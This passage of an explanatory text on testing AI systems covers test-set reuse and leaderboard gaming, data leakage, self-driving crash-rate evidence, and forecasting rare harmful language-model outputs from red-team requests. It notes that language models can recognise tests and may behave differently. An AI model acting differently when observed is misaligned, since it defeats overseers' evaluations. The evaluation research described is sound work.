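A local test can become outdated as roads, patients or habits change. The easiest change to monitor is how often known conditions occur. With the failure rates in the taxi example, the overall rate is 0.1 per cent plus 1.9 percentage points times the share of encounters at night. If the limit is 0.5 per cent, the company has to act when that share exceeds 21 per cent. It can count night encounters without labelling any images.

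Unfamiliar situations are harder to notice. Many monitors, like the one Sahu and Carlan added to their stop-sign network, compare each input with the training data and flag it if it looks unusual. But an unusual input does not always cause an error. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), which examines classifiers of radar images, a monitor flagged most images in one data set as outliers, although the classifiers still labelled them accurately. On another data set, the network with the most outliers was also the most accurate.

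Classifiers can also make errors on familiar-looking inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 image classifiers. One common monitor, which measures how close an image lies to known examples, had an AUROC of 0.88 for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones, but 0.63 for separating the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers. More accurate classifiers tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar images up to an accuracy of about 76 per cent, but above that, detection tended to get worse as accuracy rose.

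Developers can overestimate a monitor in the same way as a detector. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines monitors fitted with examples of unfamiliar images. These monitors did better in tests when the images came from a collection used in the fitting than when they came from a new one. Fitting on more collections reduced the overestimate, which was still shrinking when the experimenters ran out of collections. A monitor for the car therefore needs its own test with kinds of unfamiliar images that its developers did not have when fitting it.

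Because of these limits, a company also has to regularly label a random sample of ordinary operation. If the detector's miss rate has risen from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a sample of 300 encounters has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one miss. The chance is 26 per cent even if the detector hasn't changed, so after a single miss the company should label a larger sample before withdrawing the car. Dutta and colleagues similarly recalculated the sepsis model's performance every week and found no decline over the study period.

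The labels must not depend on what the system did. In the study of four health systems, a case counts as sepsis only if a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the model look more accurate than it is, although the number of sepsis cases did not change after the hospitals introduced version 2. For the pedestrian detector, annotators should search the raw recordings for people and not only review the moments when the car braked, because a person the detector missed may not appear anywhere else in the log.

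## Does a test set stay fair when developers use it again?

When monitoring shows that a detector has got worse, its developers retrain it, and someone has to test the new version. The easiest way is to run it on the same recordings as last time. Those recordings are a fair test only if they are independent of the detector, meaning they did not influence how the developers built or chose it. They can lose this independence in three ways. Test recordings, or close copies of them, can get into the training data. Developers can change the detector in response to its test scores. They can also test many versions and report only the best result. Each of these tends to make the measured failure rate too low, and the confidence bounds in the earlier examples then no longer hold.

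### The best of many scores

Picking the highest score inflates it even if nobody learns anything from the others. Suppose 100 models each have a true accuracy of 90 per cent and make their errors independently on the same 1,000 test cases. Chance moves each score by a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95 percentage points.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring model gets about 92.4 per cent, but it would get about 90 per cent on new cases. Real models share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller. If the correlation between any two models' scores is 0.75, the top score is about 91.2 per cent.

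Using test results to select a detector makes those results less reliable, more so when the test has a pass mark. A detector that misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians on average has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test that requires 2,995 encounters without a miss. If a manufacturer tests 20 such detectors and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

The assessor can correct for this if the developers fix all *k* models before anyone sees a result. For a single model and *n* cases, the probability that the score differs from the true accuracy by more than *ε* is at most 2exp(−2*ε*²*n*), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that this happens to at least one of *k* models is at most *k* times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this bound:

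P(some score is off by more than *ε*) ≤ 2*k* exp(−2*ε*²*n*).

With 1,000 cases and 95 per cent confidence, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 6.4 for 100 models and 8.0 for 10,000. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models. The detector's test also lengthens slowly as more detectors are tested. To have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing any of 20 unacceptable detectors, the assessor must require 5,989 encounters without a miss, twice as many as for one detector.

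### Why learning from scores is worse

The bound fails if developers choose each model after seeing the scores of earlier ones. They may test only 100 models, but different scores would have led them to different models, so *k* has to be the number of models they could have tested across all possible series of scores.

A developer can use repeated submissions to raise their score on a test without building a useful model. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the developer submits random guesses. Each submission has a true accuracy of 50 per cent, but some score 51 or 52 by luck. The developer reverses all the answers in every submission that scored below 50, then combines the submissions by majority vote. Each submission now contains a little information about the hidden answers, and the vote combines it.

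| Random submissions | Best single score | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | about 54% | about 60% | 50% |
| 1,001 | about 55% | about 79% | 50% |

More submissions hardly improve the best single score, but they do improve the majority vote. According to Blum and Hardt, the error of an ordinary leaderboard, which ranks participants by their best score so far, can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. They also cite proofs that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can accurately score many more than *n*² models chosen this way.

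Repeatedly tuning a model on a test set can inflate its score, much as submitting many random guesses can. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics competition on Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning contests. One team adjusted its model semi-automatically to raise its score on the public leaderboard. The team finished first there but eighth on the data that the organisers had held back.

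### Limiting what a score reveals

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that test data stay valid for longer if developers receive less information about them. If all the answers developers have received from the test data fit into *b* bits, those answers can have led to at most 2ᵇ different models. The assessor can then use the bound for *k* models fixed in advance, with 2ᵇ in place of *k*, so fewer bits give a smaller margin of error.

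The reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what developers learn from the hidden test data. It compares each model's average result on the training data with its average on the hidden data. If the two are close, the developers receive only a confirmation. If they differ, which suggests that the model has overfitted, the developers receive a value with random noise added. The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that the developers do not overfit too often. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the algorithm can handle grows only with the square of that size. This limit could matter for a neural network, which often fits its training data much better than new data and would then trigger the noisy answer almost every time. Developers could avoid this by comparing results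 on the hidden data with results on separate development data.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a method suited to leaderboards, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. With a margin of one percentage point and a previous best of 90 per cent, a model that scores 90.6 leaves the leaderboard at 90, and one that scores 91.3 moves it to 91. Participants learn little from small differences, which are mostly luck. In a simulated attack designed to create as much bias as possible, the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true values, while those of Kaggle's usual leaderboard quickly became inaccurate. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly.

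The Ladder's mathematical guarantee is too weak for a strict safety requirement. With 100 submissions and 10,000 test cases, even the best margin guarantees only that the published score is within about 15 percentage points of the best model's true accuracy, at 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

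### What happened to ImageNet and Kaggle

The theory describes the worst case, and researchers have checked how much harm reuse does in practice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, two image collections that developers had used to compare models for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid people to confirm what each showed. They then ran existing models on the new images, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

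Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models' rankings hardly changed.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

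Chance could explain only about one percentage point of the drop. The rest could come from reuse or from harder images. Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones: each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Reuse should have had the opposite effect, because developers of newer models had more years of published scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues therefore mainly attribute the drop to a slight shift towards harder images, though they acknowledge that they cannot rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

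Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison. The organisers split the test data into a public part, which determines the scores participants see during the contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. The split is usually random, so both parts are equally hard. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

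Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within two percentage points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Of the five competitions with larger gaps, four had very small test sets (one contained recordings from only seven people), and the fifth had not divided its data randomly. The researchers also examined the top tenth of submissions, which should be the most adapted to the public data. In the four largest accuracy competitions, those submissions showed more gaps than chance would produce, but only of about one percentage point. They suggest at least 10,000 test cases as a reasonable protection against this kind of overfitting.

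They deliberately did not study changes in rank, because chance alone can reshuffle many participants with nearly equal scores. The team's fall from first to eighth in the physics competition therefore does not contradict their findings. Some overfitting does occur in routine work. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found at least some overfitting to the validation score in about 40 per cent of the automated searches for the best model settings that it examined. Neural networks were among the more susceptible models.

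These results are reassuring for someone comparing models, but less so for an assessor who needs an absolute failure rate. The best ImageNet model stayed near the top of the ranking while its error rate rose from 17 to 28 per cent. A gap of one percentage point counts as small on Kaggle, but it equals 10 misses per 1,000 encounters, ten times the pedestrian detector's limit.

### When test data leak into training

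A scientist who builds and tests a model alone usually has the whole data set, including the test answers that Kaggle hides from its participants. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews of research that uses machine learning, from 17 fields. Every review reported leakage, which gives a model information during training or testing that it would not have in real use, and together they identified 294 affected papers. A later version of the list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals do not show how common leakage is across science, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found errors. But in some of the reviews, most of the papers examined had leakage, including 156 of 171 in law.

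Kapoor and Narayanan describe eight types of leakage. Some are plain mistakes, such as having no separate test set or leaving duplicates across the training and test sets. Others are harder to notice. In one study, a model predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for it. In another, researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but their training and test data contained different images of the same patients.

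Leakage can also change a scientific conclusion. Several papers in leading political science journals reported that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In some of them, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in four such papers, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

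The pedestrian detector's developers would make a similar mistake if they split their encounters at random. Suppose the detector misses 0.5 per 1,000 encounters on drives it trained on and 2 per 1,000 on new drives. If 80 per cent of the test encounters come from drives that also supplied training data, the measured rate is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 per 1,000.

The detector appears to meet its limit of 1 miss per 1,000 but misses 2 per 1,000 on new drives. This gap does not shrink as the test grows, unlike the error from luck in choosing the best of 100 models.

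Leakage is especially hard to prevent in language models because developers train them on vast amounts of internet text, where test questions may appear with their answers, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. If a model can solve half of all new problems but has memorised the answers to 30 per cent of a benchmark, it scores 65 per cent. Such scores may still rank models correctly if all of them have memorised the same answers, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they have.

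### Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, users enter a request, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. New requests arrive every day, so a model cannot simply memorise the answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could still gain an advantage by privately testing many versions of a model. They identified 27 versions that Meta had tested privately shortly before it released Llama 4.

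To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. In a second trial, they submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena, which runs the ranking, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical models overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes the better of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The two sides disagree about the size of this benefit. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest a gain of 50 to 100 points, though the larger figure is for 10 versions and the smaller for 20. LMArena replies that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ, and estimates a gain of about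 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. As a rough check, if the margins in the trial with identical models are 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average.

LMArena also points out that the gain disappears as users cast new votes on the released model. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena planned to mark its score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. New votes remove the luck from the score, but private testing also helps a company pick the version that Arena's users like best, which may not be the best for other purposes. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, adds that publishing the private scores would have helped outsiders judge how well companies build models.

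Singh and colleagues also trained a model on data from the Arena. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test with fixed questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena notes that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not apply to human votes. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the matter.

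### Testing again after every update

The most reliable choice for a safety assessment is a sealed test set, meaning data that the developers have neither seen nor received scores from before the final assessment, so the assessor can use it only once. A manufacturer that updates its detector every month would need 12 sets of 2,995 encounters, or 35,940 a year. A company with cars on the road can easily record that many, but annotators have to label them all. Even with a new set for each version, if all 12 versions were exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one passed.

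The assessor can reuse a hidden set more safely by telling the developers only whether each version passed. There is one possible first version. The second may depend on the first verdict, so there are two possibilities for it, then four for the third, and 4,095 in total over 12 updates. To keep the chance that any unacceptable version passes during the year below 5 per cent, the assessor needs

ln(4,095 / 0.05) / −ln 0.999 ≈ 11,308

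encounters without a miss. That is less than a third of the labelling, with stronger protection for the public. The disadvantage is that good detectors fail more often. To pass a given test nine times out of ten, a detector may miss only about 1 in 107,000 pedestrians, compared with 1 in 28,000 in the shorter test. The calculation also assumes that the number of updates is fixed in advance and that the developers learn nothing else about the recordings.

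Developers will want to see which encounters their detector missed, because they cannot repair it if they know only that it failed. Once the assessor shows them, the set is no longer a fair test, and replacing only the missed encounters does not make it fair again. Suppose a detector misses 6 pedestrians in 3,000 encounters, twice the permitted rate, and the assessor replaces those six encounters with new ones. The same detector would then pass about 99 per cent of the time, because it has already handled the other 2,994. The assessor should give the developers the whole set as development data and collect a new test set.

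Secrecy also makes a test set harder for outsiders to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process. OpenAI's engineers could find the broken problems in SWE-bench Verified only because they could read them, and a hidden set may contain similar errors. The assessor can reduce this risk by having an independent reviewer check the labels, or by publishing each set after its last use.

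ITU's *Artificial intelligence technical test specification* (2023), guidance on medical AI from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, recommends changing test data regularly because a fixed set gradually stops revealing new defects. It also warns that participants can submit dummy models to discover the properties of hidden data.

None of these measures helps if the new recordings resemble the training data too closely. The manufacturer should keep all recordings from one drive on the same side of the split, which is easy if it has kept good records. If it claims that the detector works in new towns, it also has to keep whole towns out of the training data. It should test on recordings made after the last training recording if it makes a claim about next month's traffic. Developers then can't train on the newest recordings, which might improve the detector most. They can add those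 recordings to the training data after the test, but the retrained detector then needs its own test.

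## Can tests measure very rare failures?

If the detector may miss 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, the assessor needs only about 3,000 encounters, so a new test set for every update is practical. Deaths on the road are far rarer. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher.

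They used the same calculation as for the detector, with miles in place of encounters. If nobody dies during the test and the assessor wants 95 per cent confidence, the required distance is

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover it.

### What the 275 million miles assume

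This distance is a minimum, because the test allows no deaths. Cars as deadly as human drivers would be involved in an average of three deaths over that distance. Even cars 20 per cent safer would have only a 9 per cent chance of completing it without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also considered tests that allow some deaths, and repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes.

| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
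|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if the test has no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate below that of human drivers, if the cars are 20% safer and should pass 80% of the time | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

A manufacturer can measure crashes much sooner than deaths, but a low crash rate supports a claim about deaths only if self-driving cars have about as many deaths per crash as human drivers. A car could avoid most minor collisions and still occasionally drive at full speed into something its sensors missed.

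The calculation also assumes that miles are independent and that the chance of a death stays the same, although software updates can change it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that developers would have to redesign the car after a death, after which the earlier miles might no longer count. Prior evidence also changes how many miles are needed. Using conservative Bayesian inference, they calculate that an assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

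Failures may also come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that a sudden change in driving conditions can cause a car to make several mistakes in a row. They found that an assessor should sometimes be less confident after a test with no failures than after one with a few, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

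The number of years depends on fleet size. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, asks why RAND assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and 275 million in a little over five months. But a fleet of that size would normally belong to customers, so the manufacturer would get most of the evidence after releasing the car.

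### Oversampling dangerous situations

Most miles are uneventful and tell a tester almost nothing about crashes. She can save time by simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose that in 1 of 10,000 trips a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The tester places 5,000 of 10,000 simulated trips in this situation, and the car fails in 50 of them. The other 5,000 are ordinary trips, and the car fails in none. The estimated failure rate is

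1/10,000 × 50/5,000 + 9,999/10,000 × 0/5,000 = 1 per million trips.

If she had drawn trips at random, she would have needed about 50 million to see 50 failures, so oversampling made the test 5,000 times shorter.

The estimate is weak because it treats the failure rate on ordinary trips as zero. After 5,000 ordinary trips without a failure, the upper 95 per cent limit on that rate is about 600 per million, which is 600 times the overall estimate. To show that ordinary trips add no more than one failure per million, she would need about 3 million of them without a failure, and most of the saving would disappear. She can rely on the low figure only if she has other reasons to believe that nearly all failures involve pedestrians stepping out from behind vans.

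In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) train a neural network to create the dangerous situations. They model ordinary traffic from recordings of real drivers, which gives a probability for every sequence of manoeuvres by the surrounding vehicles. In the test, these vehicles mostly drive normally, but at selected moments the network makes one of them more likely than a real driver to do something hazardous, such as cutting in. They weight each crash as in the taxi example, dividing the probability of its sequence in ordinary traffic by its probability in the test. This keeps the estimate correct on average, as long as the test can produce every sequence that leads to a crash in ordinary traffic.

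Such a network is hard to train because most simulated moments involve almost no danger. Feng and colleagues remove those moments from the training data, based on how likely a crash is within a short time, such as the next second. In one experiment this removed 99.3 per cent of time steps. The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate with a margin of error of 30 per cent, and how many were needed in ordinary traffic.

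| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

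On the short highway, the car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 tests with trained traffic and in 1.6 of every 10 million with ordinary traffic. An average crash in the trained traffic therefore counted as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, and the corrected rate for each type of crash agreed with the rate from those tests within the precision of the experiment.

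A manufacturer that uses the method to avoid those 234 million tests can still miss a rare failure, as the tester could with her 5,000 ordinary trips. Suppose its car also crashes once in a million tests, six times the rate Feng and colleagues measured, for a reason that the danger measure does not recognise, such as a software fault on an empty road. The trained traffic does not make this crash more frequent, so there is a 91 per cent chance that it never appears in 91,000 tests. The method's estimates would still be correct on average across many such manufacturers, but only because the few that saw the crash would get far higher estimates than the rest.

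### How well does a simulation match the road?

Importance sampling corrects for how often situations occur, but it cannot correct errors in the simulation. Feng and colleagues report agreement between two simulations, one with trained traffic and one with ordinary traffic. They argue that the ordinary version represents the real world because they built it from recorded driving. That is a reason to trust its traffic, but a comparison with crashes on real roads would be stronger evidence.

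Feng and colleagues partly answer this objection with their track tests, in which they drove a real Lincoln whose brakes and steering behaved as they would in use, though the surrounding vehicles were still virtual. Their model mainly covers road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and they leave weather and other conditions to future work. We can therefore learn little from the speed-up about whether a camera would recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain.

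A small error in a simulator can make the estimated failure rate badly wrong. Suppose the simulated brakes are slightly too good, so that the car fails in 1 per cent of the parked-van cases in the simulator but in 3 per cent on the road. The true rate is then three failures per million trips instead of one, and running more simulations makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. The tester can check the simulator by repeating the situation on a track with a dummy. In 300 runs she should see about three failures if the simulator is right and nine if the true rate is 3 per cent. She can do 300 runs for the few situations that contribute most to her estimate, but not for every situation in which the simulator might be wrong.

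### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A tester who has seen no failures can still measure how close the system came to one. The pedestrian detector must report a person by the time the car is 50 metres away, so she could record the distance at which it first reports each person. Suppose the shortest distance is 90 metres in a typical set of 100 encounters and 75 metres in a typical set of 1,000. If it keeps falling by 15 metres with every tenfold increase in encounters, it will reach 50 metres at about 46,000. She would predict about one miss in 46,000 encounters after testing 1,000.

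This prediction assumes that rare failures are more extreme versions of ordinary difficulties. The detector described earlier misses every wheelchair user on rainy nights, and these cases make up 1 in 10,000 encounters. Its miss rate would be more than four times the predicted rate, and the recorded distances would probably not reveal the problem.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the idea to language models. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that almost always produces a refusal may still have a small probability of producing a harmful answer. The researchers measure this probability for each request and examine how the highest one grows with the number of requests. Their method assumes that −log *p*, where *p* is the highest probability, follows a power law. For example, suppose the worst of 100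 requests succeeds once in 10⁶ attempts and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the forecast is

1 in 10^2.67, or about 1 in 460, for the worst of 10,000 requests, and

1 in 10^1.78, or about 1 in 60, for the worst of 100,000.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of very high and very low values, gives some reason to expect this pattern. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest values in the test.

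In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had another model write up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability of one particular harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They could calculate this probability without generating thousands of replies. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests.

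They also ran a smaller test, closer to real use, in which they counted how often sampled answers contained a key piece of information. The method's predictions were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. In 75 per cent of cases, it correctly predicted whether any request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can still serve as a warning. If it suggests that at least one of the next 100,000 requests will probably get past the model's safeguards, the developer has good reason to strengthen them before release. But an error that large is too great for deciding that a model is safe enough to release, especially when a third of the forecasts underestimate the risk. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many requests as they had measured, whereas popular models receive billions of requests a day. They also drew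 the measured requests and the forecast ones from the same source. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model, and that forecasts can change with the particular requests in the test.

Interventions by safety drivers are hard to interpret as near misses for self-driving cars. Zhao and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean a safer car. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and become worse at stepping in. A company can also concentrate on reducing interventions instead of danger. Feng and colleagues compare about 20 interventions per million miles with about 1.9 crashes per million miles for human drivers, and conclude that self-driving cars are still substantially less safe. They admit that the intervention rate may be biased. A more basic problem is that nobody knows how many of the 20 interventions prevented a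 crash.

### What Waymo's driving record shows

Tests before release therefore leave the rate of serious crashes uncertain, so some of the evidence has to come from use after release. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the largest published record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance RAND calculated. Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

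| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap, because the exact 95 per cent interval for 3 observed events extends only to about 9, which is still roughly 85 per cent fewer than 58.

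Waymo's record still does not pass RAND's test. It counts deaths and serious injuries together, while RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. RAND also compared self-driving cars with human drivers on all American roads, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with little or no snow.

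Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that American law requires of companies with automated cars, and human crashes from police records. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, applied the same approach to the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars drive, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's would still be about 74 per cent lower.

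Other differences are harder to remove. Waymo could not adjust for time of day because it lacks suitable data on when people drive. The human figures include drunk and tired drivers and older cars, so they compare Waymo's cars with present traffic, not with a careful driver in a new car. Waymo says these results do not establish whether its cars are safe enough. It decides that with a safety case before each release.

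An independent study reached a similar conclusion with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). From 736 reported crashes involving several companies' cars, its researchers kept only the 22 per cent they judged serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police, including 64 by Waymo's cars in driverless operation. On this count, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than human drivers'. Even if the researchers had wrongly discarded half of Waymo's relevant crashes, its rate would still have been 36 per cent lower.

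The result varied widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. Waymo's own figures show a similar spread between types of crash. Its cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

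A good crash rate can also hide a failure to meet a specific requirement. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Suppose a driverless fleet meets a bus doing this once every 10,000 miles and illegally passes 1 in 50 of them, and that one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would pass about 540 buses illegally, but the expected number of injuries would be only 0.05, so the crash statistics would almost certainly not reveal the fault. To find it, the company has to track how its cars behave at school buses. It can do this early, since the first million miles would include about 100 encounters.

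### Letting exposure grow with the evidence

If only use can supply the evidence, a regulator can limit the risk by letting a company expand in proportion to its record. After *n* miles without a death, the upper 95 per cent limit on the death rate is about 3/*n* per mile. If the company may then drive another *n*/10 miles, the expected number of deaths in that stage is at most

*n*/10 × 3/*n* = 0.3.

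The result is the same at every stage because the uncertainty about the rate shrinks as the distance grows. A company that starts with a record of 1 million miles and extends it by a tenth at each stage would reach 275 million miles after 59 stages if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock make a similar but less mathematical recommendation. They want pilot studies before widespread use, and regulation that authorities plan from the start to revise as evidence arrives, for instance through scheduled safety reviews.

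The calculation works only if each new stage resembles the earlier ones. If the company enters a snowy city or installs new software, its record is weaker evidence of what will happen next. A regulator could then require the company to return to a smaller fleet until it has built up a record under the new conditions.

The main objection is that the public bears the early risk. In the first stage of 100,000 miles, a limit of 0.3 deaths permits a death rate 275 times that of human drivers. Pedestrians and cyclists have not agreed to take part, and the company gains most if the trial succeeds. Even at the end, the test can reject cars that are as deadly as human drivers only when some of those cars kill people.

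Supporters can reply that if the cars are safer than human drivers, delaying their release also leads to deaths. This is a good argument for a car whose safety is already well supported, but early in a trial nobody knows whether it applies. Evidence gathered before release therefore has to justify the first stages. Track tests, simulation, a safety case and a period with trained safety drivers can show that a rate 275 times the human one is very unlikely, but not that the rate is below the human one. Kalra and Paddock also propose that developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability during pilot studies, which would help compensate victims but not reduce their number.

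Staged release also requires mileage data that American regulators do not always receive. According to IIHS, companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. The institute counted 70 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, Zoox and other companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for any of them. A regulator with the same data could not tell whether those companies' cars were safe enough to justify a larger fleet.

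## Does a system behave in use as it did in the test?

A regulator who lets a fleet grow as its driving record grows assumes that the cars will keep behaving as they did while they built up that record. The earlier estimates all depend on a similar assumption, that a system responds to a situation the same way whether or not someone is testing it. The sum *θ* = Σ Op(*x*) over the failing situations describes both the test and the road only if that assumption holds.

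An unchanged pedestrian detector gives the same output for the same image in a test and in real driving. Its performance in use may still differ from the test, because people may change how they behave around the car, and the manufacturer may change the software. Unlike the detector, language models can often recognise a test and might behave differently as a result.

### When people react to the system

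Suppose, before driverless taxis arrive in a town, pedestrians step out without looking in 1 in every 100 encounters. The detector misses 2 per cent of these people, because they appear late, and 0.05 per cent of everyone else, which makes about 0.7 misses per 1,000 encounters. After a year, people have come to expect the taxis to stop, and they step out without looking in 5 in every 100 encounters. The detector now misses about 1.5 people per 1,000 encounters and no longer meets its requirement, although the network has not changed.

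If testers knew the new share, they could correct for it by weighting, but recordings made before the taxis arrived cannot show a habit that people picked up from the taxis. A trial with safety drivers may not reveal the habit either, because pedestrians can see someone at the wheel. The manufacturer therefore has to track such habits while the fleet is still small.

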